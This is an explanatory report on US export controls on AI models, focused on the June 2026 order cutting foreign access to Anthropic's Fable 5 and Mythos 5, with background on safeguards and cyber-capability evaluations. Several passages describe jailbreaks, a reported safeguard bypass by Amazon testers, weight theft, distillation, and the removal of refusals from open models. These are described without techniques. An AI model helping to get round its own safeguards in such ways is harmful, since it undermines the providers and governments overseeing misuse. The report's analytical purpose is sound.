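# Export controls on AI models: security reasons, other motives, and what governments know about model vulnerabilities

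## How AI models are served, protected and controlled

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who abroad may have them. Governments designed these rules for weapons and for civilian goods with military uses. In recent years the United States has extended them to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and then to AI models themselves. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) called the order the first enforcement of export controls against access to an AI model.

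A control on an AI model can restrict the file that contains the model, use of the model over a network, or only some of its answers. These restrictions affect very different groups of people.

### Holding a model and using one

A large AI model is a very big file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model gives good answers. To run the model, a computer loads the weights into the memory of its chips and uses them to do arithmetic on the user's text. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can therefore run a private copy without an account, permission or any further contact with the developer.

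Most users never hold a model's weights. When someone in Nairobi types a question, the text travels over the internet to a data centre that may be in Virginia, where the provider's chips run the model on it, and the answer travels back. Companies that build products on a model do the same through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. A customer abroad can therefore use a model whose weights have never left the United States, and a rule that restricts only the export of weights would not affect that customer. As Rozenshtein points out, such a rule would mainly affect members of the provider's own staff who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents.

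When people use a model remotely, its provider can refuse a request, change the model overnight, close an account or switch the model off for everyone. A developer gives up this control if it publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies once people have them. A model released this way is called open-weight, while a closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps to itself.

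"Remote access" can also mean renting the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, as it does in the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Someone who rents chips can train their own model on them, while someone who uses another company's model gets only its answers. According to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), Washington was worried that Chinese companies could still use advanced chips in data centres outside China, even though American firms have typically needed a licence to sell such chips to China since October 2022. The US rule of November 2026 concerns renting chips, whereas the June order to Anthropic concerned the use of models.

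### Safeguards, and three different failures

Providers try to stop their models from helping with dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. They first give the model extra training to decline such requests. They also use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Staff and software then monitor accounts over time, because a series of requests can look suspicious even if each one looks harmless.

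Anthropic calls its version of this approach defence in depth. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it aims to ensure that any way round the safeguards is either narrow or takes a lot of resources to find, and to catch the rest through monitoring. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks, which it says has hurt it somewhat with customers. It also said it suspects that no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to attack. This admission helps Anthropic's side of the dispute, because a flaw that every provider shares is a weak reason to act against one of them.

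Refusal training changes the model's weights, so it is copied along with them, although a person who holds the weights can undo much of it with some more training. Classifiers and account monitoring run on the provider's machines. Much of the difference between a jailbreak and a theft is that someone jailbreaking the hosted model still has to get past the classifiers and monitoring, while someone running stolen weights elsewhere does not.

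In a jailbreak, a user prompts the model in a way that bypasses its safeguards. This may unlock a single narrow task or, if the jailbreak is "universal", a whole class of harmful behaviour. The user does not obtain the weights, and the requests still pass through the provider's servers, so the provider has a chance to notice them, improve its classifiers and close the account.

Theft of weights means that an intruder or an insider copies the weights file without permission. The provider then cannot monitor how the thief uses the copy, patch it or turn it off. Distillation is similar to theft, but the copier trains a second model on the answers of the first, and the second acquires some of the first one's abilities. The copier can do this as a paying customer, without obtaining the weights.

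Misuse is harm that a person does with a model, and it requires neither a jailbreak nor a theft. For example, a code owner who wants to repair security flaws and an attacker who wants to exploit them can ask a model to find them in the same words. If the model helps the attacker, its safeguards have not necessarily failed, because nobody tricked it. Jailbreaks and thefts can also happen without misuse. A tester might find a jailbreak and report it, or a foreign intelligence service might steal a model and only study it.

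Theft of a model's weights, jailbreaking, and misuse through ordinary-sounding questions call for largely different policies. A ban on foreign users does not stop an American citizen from jailbreaking a model. Better server security would stop some thieves but no jailbreakers. Even a model with perfect safeguards and perfectly secure weights will sometimes help a fraudster whose questions sound ordinary.

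### Export control from the ground up

Dual-use items, such as precision machine tools, encryption programs and fast chips, have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls their export under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). BIS's detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

An exporter first determines whether the EAR apply to an item. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, they apply to everything in the United States and to every item of US origin, wherever it is. They also apply to foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American content (usually 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for a few destinations) and to some products that foreign factories make with American technology. They do not apply to published information and software,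 with some exceptions for encryption. This makes open-weight models hard to control under the EAR, and BIS expressly exempted them when it first wrote a control on weights.

Some items under the EAR can be exported without permission. To find out whether an item needs it, exporters consult the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips have the number 3A090. The weights of the most capable closed models had the number 4E091 between January 2025 and November 2026. Items under the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99, and most of them can be exported to most places without permission. BIS can also classify an item temporarily while it decides on a permanent classification.

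Whether a listed item needs a licence, which is BIS's permission for a transaction, depends on the item's destination, recipient and intended use. BIS starts from a presumption of approval for some destinations and a presumption of denial for others, and licence exceptions let certain transactions go ahead without an application. All the recent AI rules refer to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

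Suppose now that a company holds a file of weights that BIS controls.

- If it sends the file from California to a data centre in Japan, that is an export, and a transmission over a cable counts as much as a crate on a ship.
- If the Japanese recipient sends the file on to Malaysia, that is a re-export, and US law still applies to it.
- If the file stays in Japan but passes to another firm there, or the same firm puts it to a new use, that is an in-country transfer, although nothing has crossed a border.

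The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. Letting the person inspect the technology, or talking to them about it, can count as a release. If a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco studies controlled technical documents, for example, the law treats that as an export to France. BIS exempts naturalised citizens and permanent residents, according to its guidance page *Deemed exports*. A firm outside the United States may also need authorisation for a deemed re-export if it shares controlled American technology with an employee from a third country.

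Deemed exports cover technology and source code but not object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine executes. Whether they cover a model's weights therefore depends on how the regulations classify the weights, and BIS placed 4E091, its entry for model weights, in the technology group.

Under Part 734, a company that stores unclassified technology or software abroad has not exported it if strong end-to-end encryption protects it throughout, no third party has the key, and the company did not deliberately store it in a D:5 country. This helps with storing model weights overseas but much less with running them there, because the weights ordinarily have to be decrypted before chips can use them. A person who hands over a password, knowing that it will release controlled technology to someone without authorisation, needs the same permission as for the technology itself.

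Export rules fit remote use of a model badly, because the customer receives text and the controlled item does not leave the country. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity falls outside the EAR because the seller sends the user no commodity, software or technology. WilmerHale quotes that advice and notes that lawyers cite it widely. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export jurisdiction to foreign remote access, but it had not become law by mid-November. It is therefore far from clear that answering a foreign user's question is an export.

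BIS can also impose a licence requirement with immediate effect by sending a company a private "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for a particular item or transaction. Normally, an agency that wants a new rule publishes a draft and takes comments, which can last months. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. He thinks the June 2026 order was probably based on the same export regulations, though the government had not disclosed its legal basis when he wrote.

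### The public bodies involved

BIS is the licensing authority for dual-use items, but several other bodies recur.

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, tests AI models. It does not issue export licences.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals-intelligence service. It has a part in the voluntary framework for AI developers under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the NSA is to measure new models against a secret benchmark and decide which count as "frontier" models.
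- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian government networks and works with the NSA and the Treasury on that framework.
- The Treasury Department administers financial sanctions. BIS's announcement of the November 2026 rule credits the Treasury with writing it, together with the National Security Council, the president's coordinating body for security policy.
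- The State Department licenses exports of weapons proper, under separate regulations.
- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government, and took part in testing Fable's safeguards before its launch.

### From January 2025 to November 2026

- 13 January 2025: in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS announces the AI Diffusion Rule, which puts the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list.
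- 13 May 2025: the Commerce Department under President Trump tells its officials not to enforce the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply.
- 12 June 2026: the Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 16 November 2026: BIS releases a rule on remote access to chips that also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, with effect from its scheduled publication on 19 November.

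The November date is that of National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026); WilmerHale put the release a day earlier.

Quite a few accounts misreport the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported in May 2025 that the Commerce Department had already rescinded the rule, and Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded it immediately on his return to office. The department contributed to the mistake by putting "rescission" in the title of its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), although the text said only that BIS planned to publish a regulation to formalise the step. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* told clients at the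 time that the regulations remained unchanged. The regulations kept the entry for model weights for another eighteen months, so it was still there on the day the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, and officials still had instructions not to enforce it.

Newer American documents also use the term "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, so the name change alone does not alter anyone's legal duties. Agencies do not have to revise older regulations, which still use the term AI. Researchers, however, use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that outdoes humans at every task, as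 Tom's Hardware noted in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). BIS meant ordinary AI when it wrote in November 2026 of American leadership in "super intelligence technology".

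## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. When its classifiers flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The company lifted the cybersecurity safeguards in Mythos 5 and offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use its strongest models to find and fix flaws in their own software.

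Glasswing had already caused friction with the government. It began in April with nearly 50 partners, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more from over 15 countries, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relayed a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic then told them it had added about 50. The additions included a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, at least one agency wanted export controls before anyone reported a jailbreak of Fable.

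It is unclear how far the government had agreed to the launch. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials about the release several times and that they did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

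### Amazon's report reaches the government

Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 in its first days and got it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly told the company. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Herrera and Nolan attribute this account to two sources familiar with Amazon. They also report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the most advanced models, including those of other developers.

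Axios's sources said at least five other companies contacted senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, but Axios did not name the companies. Amazon's spokesperson would say only that governments often ask Amazon for advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic says it received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent it. It was an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lutnick required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model, including deemed exports, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes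 Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* explains that the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, and that Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's usual online portal.

Lutnick's letter named a kind of risk but apparently gave no facts to support it, so two press reports that seem to conflict can both be right. Bloomberg, in a report carried by News Times (2026), said he gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters, which also saw a copy of the letter, reported that he cited a risk of military-intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries getting hold of the models. That risk was also one of the two legal grounds he relied on. An essay for the Harvard Law Review notes that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic also complained that the letter lacked specific details, and described the jailbreak only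 as its understanding of what worried the government.

The ban applied to foreign nationals worldwide, including citizens of allied states, people working in the United States on visas, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. American citizens could still legally use both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm, while Anthropic's other models stayed available.

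The worldwide shutdown was therefore Anthropic's way of complying with the letter, which did not demand it. Some reports are unclear about this. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), for example, says the administration ordered both models disabled worldwide. But officials had asked for much the same thing by telephone earlier that day, and the export order led to it within hours.

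### Two accounts of the same Friday

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public version of the administration's case in a post on X on 13 June. He said he had talked to people inside and outside government and was setting out what he believed to be true. His account is second-hand, though unnamed officials told reporters similar things. Anthropic's version comes from its public statement of 12 June and from unnamed people close to the company.

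| | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Contact before the letter | An official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to get Fable 5 withdrawn. | A company source told Axios that the government rang at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes. |
| The request | Sacks said officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. | The same company source said officials told it to take both models down. |
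| The evidence | Sacks said a highly credible tester, trusted by both sides, had found the jailbreak. | Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique. |
| The response | Sacks said Amodei refused and put a consumer product before safety. | The company source said Anthropic explained that the technique was simple and worked on other models. |
| The order | Sacks called it a reluctant step that would end once Anthropic fixed the flaw. | Anthropic called it a misunderstanding. |

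Both sides say that officials already wanted Fable 5 withdrawn before Lutnick's letter went out, and neither says Anthropic agreed. Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw it voluntarily, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic mentioned no such request in its statement of 12 June or in its longer account at the end of the month, so neither document confirms or denies that he refused.

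Accounts differ over whether officials offered a repair as an alternative. Herrera and Nolan also describe a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models, but the 90-minute deadline left little real choice, because retraining and testing a classifier would very likely take longer. Anthropic could still have paused access while it worked on a repair, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had done so. Anthropic responded publicly that a narrow jailbreak is not a good enough reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people can use.

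Anthropic's phrase "verbal evidence" describes what the government had provided, not everything the company knew. In the same statement, Anthropic said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and Amazon had already notified it of the finding. Anthropic knew the technique, but by its own account it had no detailed explanation of why the government considered it so dangerous.

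Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in the conversations about the jailbreak. If both statements are true, Anthropic spent Friday responding to only some of the government's concerns.

Later summaries often tie the 90-minute deadline to the letter instead of the call. For example, the law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the letter. If the call came at 1 pm, as the company source said, the deadline passed at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the letter arrived.

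### Eighteen days of negotiation

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day, together with the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Lutnick held regular calls with the company. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan, but on Thursday Politico reported that a deal was in preparation that would include a joint framework for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is. Meanwhile, an Anthropic customer sued the government to have the order set aside.

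On 26 June Lutnick sent another letter, to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. He exempted Mythos 5 from the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and said appropriate safeguards were in place. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) places this letter one week after the original order, but the letters are dated two weeks apart.

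The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change, so for four days some foreign nationals could use the version with fewer safeguards but not the version with more. This makes more sense if the government was mainly worried about who was using the model, since it had approved the organisations on the list and could not approve the general public.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them. He said in a post on X that the decision followed BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now" presented (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on 1 July.

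### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letter of 30 June named three commitments by Anthropic, which Spencer Fane lists as detecting and addressing security risks proactively, working with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and informing it of malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

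The company published its own list the same day. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it made four commitments, which it described as a mixture of existing work and new proposals:

- **Testing before release.** When a model materially advances capabilities that matter to national security, Anthropic will give chosen government bodies early access to the model and its safeguards. Its own technical staff will work alongside the government's testers.
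- **Sharing information.** Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also provide its threat reports before publishing them, and take part in the government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
- **Joint research.** Anthropic will set up teams to work on priorities it shares with the government, and supply computing power for government testing and research.
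- **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The two lists only partly overlap. Reporting malicious activity is on both, and testing before release could be one of the "protocols" in Lutnick's letter. The offer of computing power has no obvious counterpart in the commitments he named. Anthropic gave no figures for how much computing power it would supply or how early it would give access, so an outsider could hardly tell whether it was keeping these promises.

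Anthropic also trained a new classifier against Amazon's technique. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also flags harmless coding requests more often. This was the kind of fix that Sacks said officials had wanted from the start, though Anthropic maintained that the technique had exposed nothing specific to Mythos.

### Mythos 5 since the order, and the gaps in the record

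Mythos 5 is available again, but it is unclear whether every partner that had it on 12 June has regained access. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it had restored access for a set of US organisations and was still working with the government to extend it to the rest of its domestic and international Glasswing partners. A one-line update on 1 July said that access to both models was restored, but did not mention the foreign partners. The launch announcement has since carried a notice that both models are available.

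Anthropic was still coordinating with the government after Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models and all destinations, although the June order no longer prevented it from giving foreign partners access to Mythos 5. It may just have been keeping to its statement at launch that it would expand access in consultation with the government. It may also have been wary of another letter.

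In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and that no such review was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. On 2 September Lutnick said in an interview that the administration now trusted Anthropic. "They've done what we asked," he said, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). He had made a similar comment about Fable 5's return on 1 July, saying, according to Bove, that the government had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

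Is-informed letters stay private, according to Just Security, so most of what outsiders know about the June letters comes from copies that reporters saw and passages that journalists and lawyers quoted. Press reports of the 26 June letter give the number of approved organisations but not the full list. The exact terms of Anthropic's commitments also remain undisclosed, according to Spencer Fane. The largest gap concerns BIS's assessment of diversion risk. Lutnick cited that risk both when he imposed the controls and when he lifted them, but in his published explanations he does not say what evidence BIS had on 12 June or how much of the change by 30 June came from the new classifier.

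## Stating the harm a control should prevent

Lutnick justified the June controls by pointing to foreign military-intelligence users, without saying what they would do with the models. Someone designing a control has to specify who would cause the harm, what the model would help them do, and what they could use instead. Otherwise nobody can check whether the control works or tell when it has stopped being useful.

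### The security reasons governments give

American officials have given four main security reasons for restricting AI models since January 2025.

One aim of export controls is to deny a capability to foreign militaries and intelligence services. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), which announced the AI Diffusion Rule, the export official Matthew Borman spoke of countering AI's "use in weapons systems and other military activities contrary to U.S. national security". A control will make a foreign service plan attacks or sift intelligence more slowly only if it keeps the service from using the model and the service has nothing comparable. The second condition is less likely to hold, at least for China, where several developers make models only months behind American ones. A country with no strong developer of its own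 can download the Chinese models.

Officials also want to stop criminals and terrorists from getting dangerous help from AI models. BIS warned in 2025 that wider access would let "malicious actors" develop chemical or biological weapons, mount powerful cyber operations and carry out mass surveillance. In June 2026 leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A control can prevent these harms only if the provider recognises dangerous customers and turns them away, and if those customers can't cause the harm without the model. Recognising them is the weakest step, because criminals lie about who they are and their questions often look like anyone else's.

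The third reason is to preserve a technical lead. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said in the same 2025 announcement that the government had a responsibility to "preserve and extend American AI leadership". BIS (2026) presented the November rule on remote access to chips as a way to stop companies getting round existing restrictions. The reasoning is fairly clear for chips, since a laboratory with fewer chips can train less, but it is less clear for finished models. A foreign laboratory that loses access to Fable 5 loses a good programming tool and perhaps a source of training data, but it can still train its own models.

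The lead argument also assumes that denying rivals access slows them more than it spurs them on. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue the reverse, that three years of chip restrictions pushed China to build cheaper, open alternatives and the gap narrowed. Their evidence is not decisive, because the gap might have narrowed even faster without the restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because Chinese companies had lost access to rented chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser also accept that a model with strong offensive cyber skills could give a hostile actor real advantages if its safeguards failed.

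Nobody seems to have decided how big a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be and getting no clear answer. A control that aims only to preserve a lead therefore has no obvious end date.

Finally, governments want to keep models from being copied. The 2025 rule set security conditions for storing the most advanced models abroad. More recently, Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Cutting off foreign customers could reduce distillation if copiers could not open accounts under other names, but they probably can. It would do very little to stop an intruder from stealing the weights, which does not require an account.

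These aims can justify different controls. A government worried about Russian military intelligence has no reason to cut off a French bank, but one that wants to keep AI's economic gains at home might want to cut off both.

### How well nationality picks out the dangerous users

The June order sorted users by nationality. This makes some sense against foreign intelligence services, which mostly employ their own citizens, but it is a poor way to find criminals. The order left an American extortionist with the legal right to use both models while taking it away from a hospital's security team in Toronto.

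Defenders of a nationality rule can answer that American police can arrest an American extortionist, and that a court can order the provider to hand over the account records. Police cannot arrest someone in a country that refuses to extradite, so denying access may be the only measure left. This is a good argument for a rule based on where users are and whether their governments cooperate, but a much weaker one for a rule that covers all foreign nationals. Canadian police work with the FBI, and a Canadian living in San Francisco is as easy to arrest as an American living there. Arresting someone after a biological attack also does not undo the harm, so a control meant to prevent such attacks has to deal with domestic misusers too.

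A nationality rule also affects the people who build the models. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals denies most engineers access to their own models. That probably overstates the effect, because many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, whom BIS exempts from its deemed-export rules. But the ban could still exclude some of the engineers who would fix a jailbreak.

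### What official tests show about cyber attack and biology

AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing institutes, have published detailed tests of models' cyber skills. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography. The easiest tasks are for a technically minded novice, and the hardest are for someone with ten years' experience.

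AISI also runs longer tests in simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since AISI began testing. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulated attacks from start to finish.

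CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared those two models with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. One of its tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of the program and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the percentage it reaches of 16 milestones, which range from crashing the program to making it run any code the attacker likes. CAISI's other main cyber test is a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

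| Model | Browser attacks: milestones reached | Hacking puzzles: solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (closed) | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |

CAISI switched off the closed models' classifiers and similar outer safeguards for these tests, so the scores are closer to what a thief or a very successful jailbreaker could do with the models than to what an ordinary customer could. The scores do not cover Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

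In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the browser program with any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the best closed models did so with 20 on average. In the simulated corporate attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks without human help once someone has told it to and given it a way in. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there is weak evidence that the model could attack a well-run bank.

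The official evidence on biological weapons is much thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more of its sensitive biological questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. None of these tests measured whether a model makes it easier for someone to produce a weapon.

The open models score almost as well as the closed ones on general science questions. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, and Mythos Preview scored 92.9. This suggests that a control on closed models would do little to restrict textbook knowledge. The best closed models may still be more helpful with practical laboratory work, but an official who bases a control on biological risk would need evidence that they are.

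### What a user could turn to instead

Counterfactual availability is whether a person who loses access to one model can get the same help elsewhere. If they can, the control inconveniences them without preventing the harm. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, so controlling only one company's model would leave an attacker with other options, unless those models' safeguards stopped the attacker. A government can extend its controls to other American companies, but it cannot recall an open-weight model.

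The 2025 control on weights took account of this by exempting open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that BIS compared models' power by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. That number is easy to write into a rule but a poor guide to danger, because two models trained with the same number of operations can have very different hacking skills.

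How good the alternatives are depends a lot on the task. In a November test by the Israeli company A Security, AI agents looked for flaws it had planted in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, found 93 per cent of them per run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The test used A Security's own agent system and did not include Anthropic's models. Still, together with the browser results, it suggests that open models are already good at finding ordinary flaws but much weaker at turning difficult ones into complete attacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly attributes the remaining gap mostly to reliability over long operations, and less to basic knowledge of cybersecurity. A control meant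 to stop people finding ordinary flaws would therefore achieve much less than one meant to stop long, automated attacks.

Safeguards also matter to the comparison, because a criminal might prefer a weaker model that never refuses to a stronger one that does. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks, and its users can remove its refusals. It is also cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run through a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6.

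### How far open models trail

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the number of months between the release of an open model and that of the first closed model that did equally well. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, on nine sets of tasks in five fields and put it about eight months behind. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and level in cyber skills with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

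Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. It found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Epoch AI found a longer lag for cyber skills alone.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
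| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | 6–7 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, cyber | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models, overall | About 6 months |
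| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models, cyber | About 4 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 but didn't estimate its lag in months, reporting only that it is better than GLM-5.2 and well below the best closed models.

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different skills and different models, but the choice of tests also matters a lot. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. CAISI put the gap at eight months, using tests it had committed to in advance, some of which are not public. Developers can tune a model to public tests, or the questions can end up in its training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

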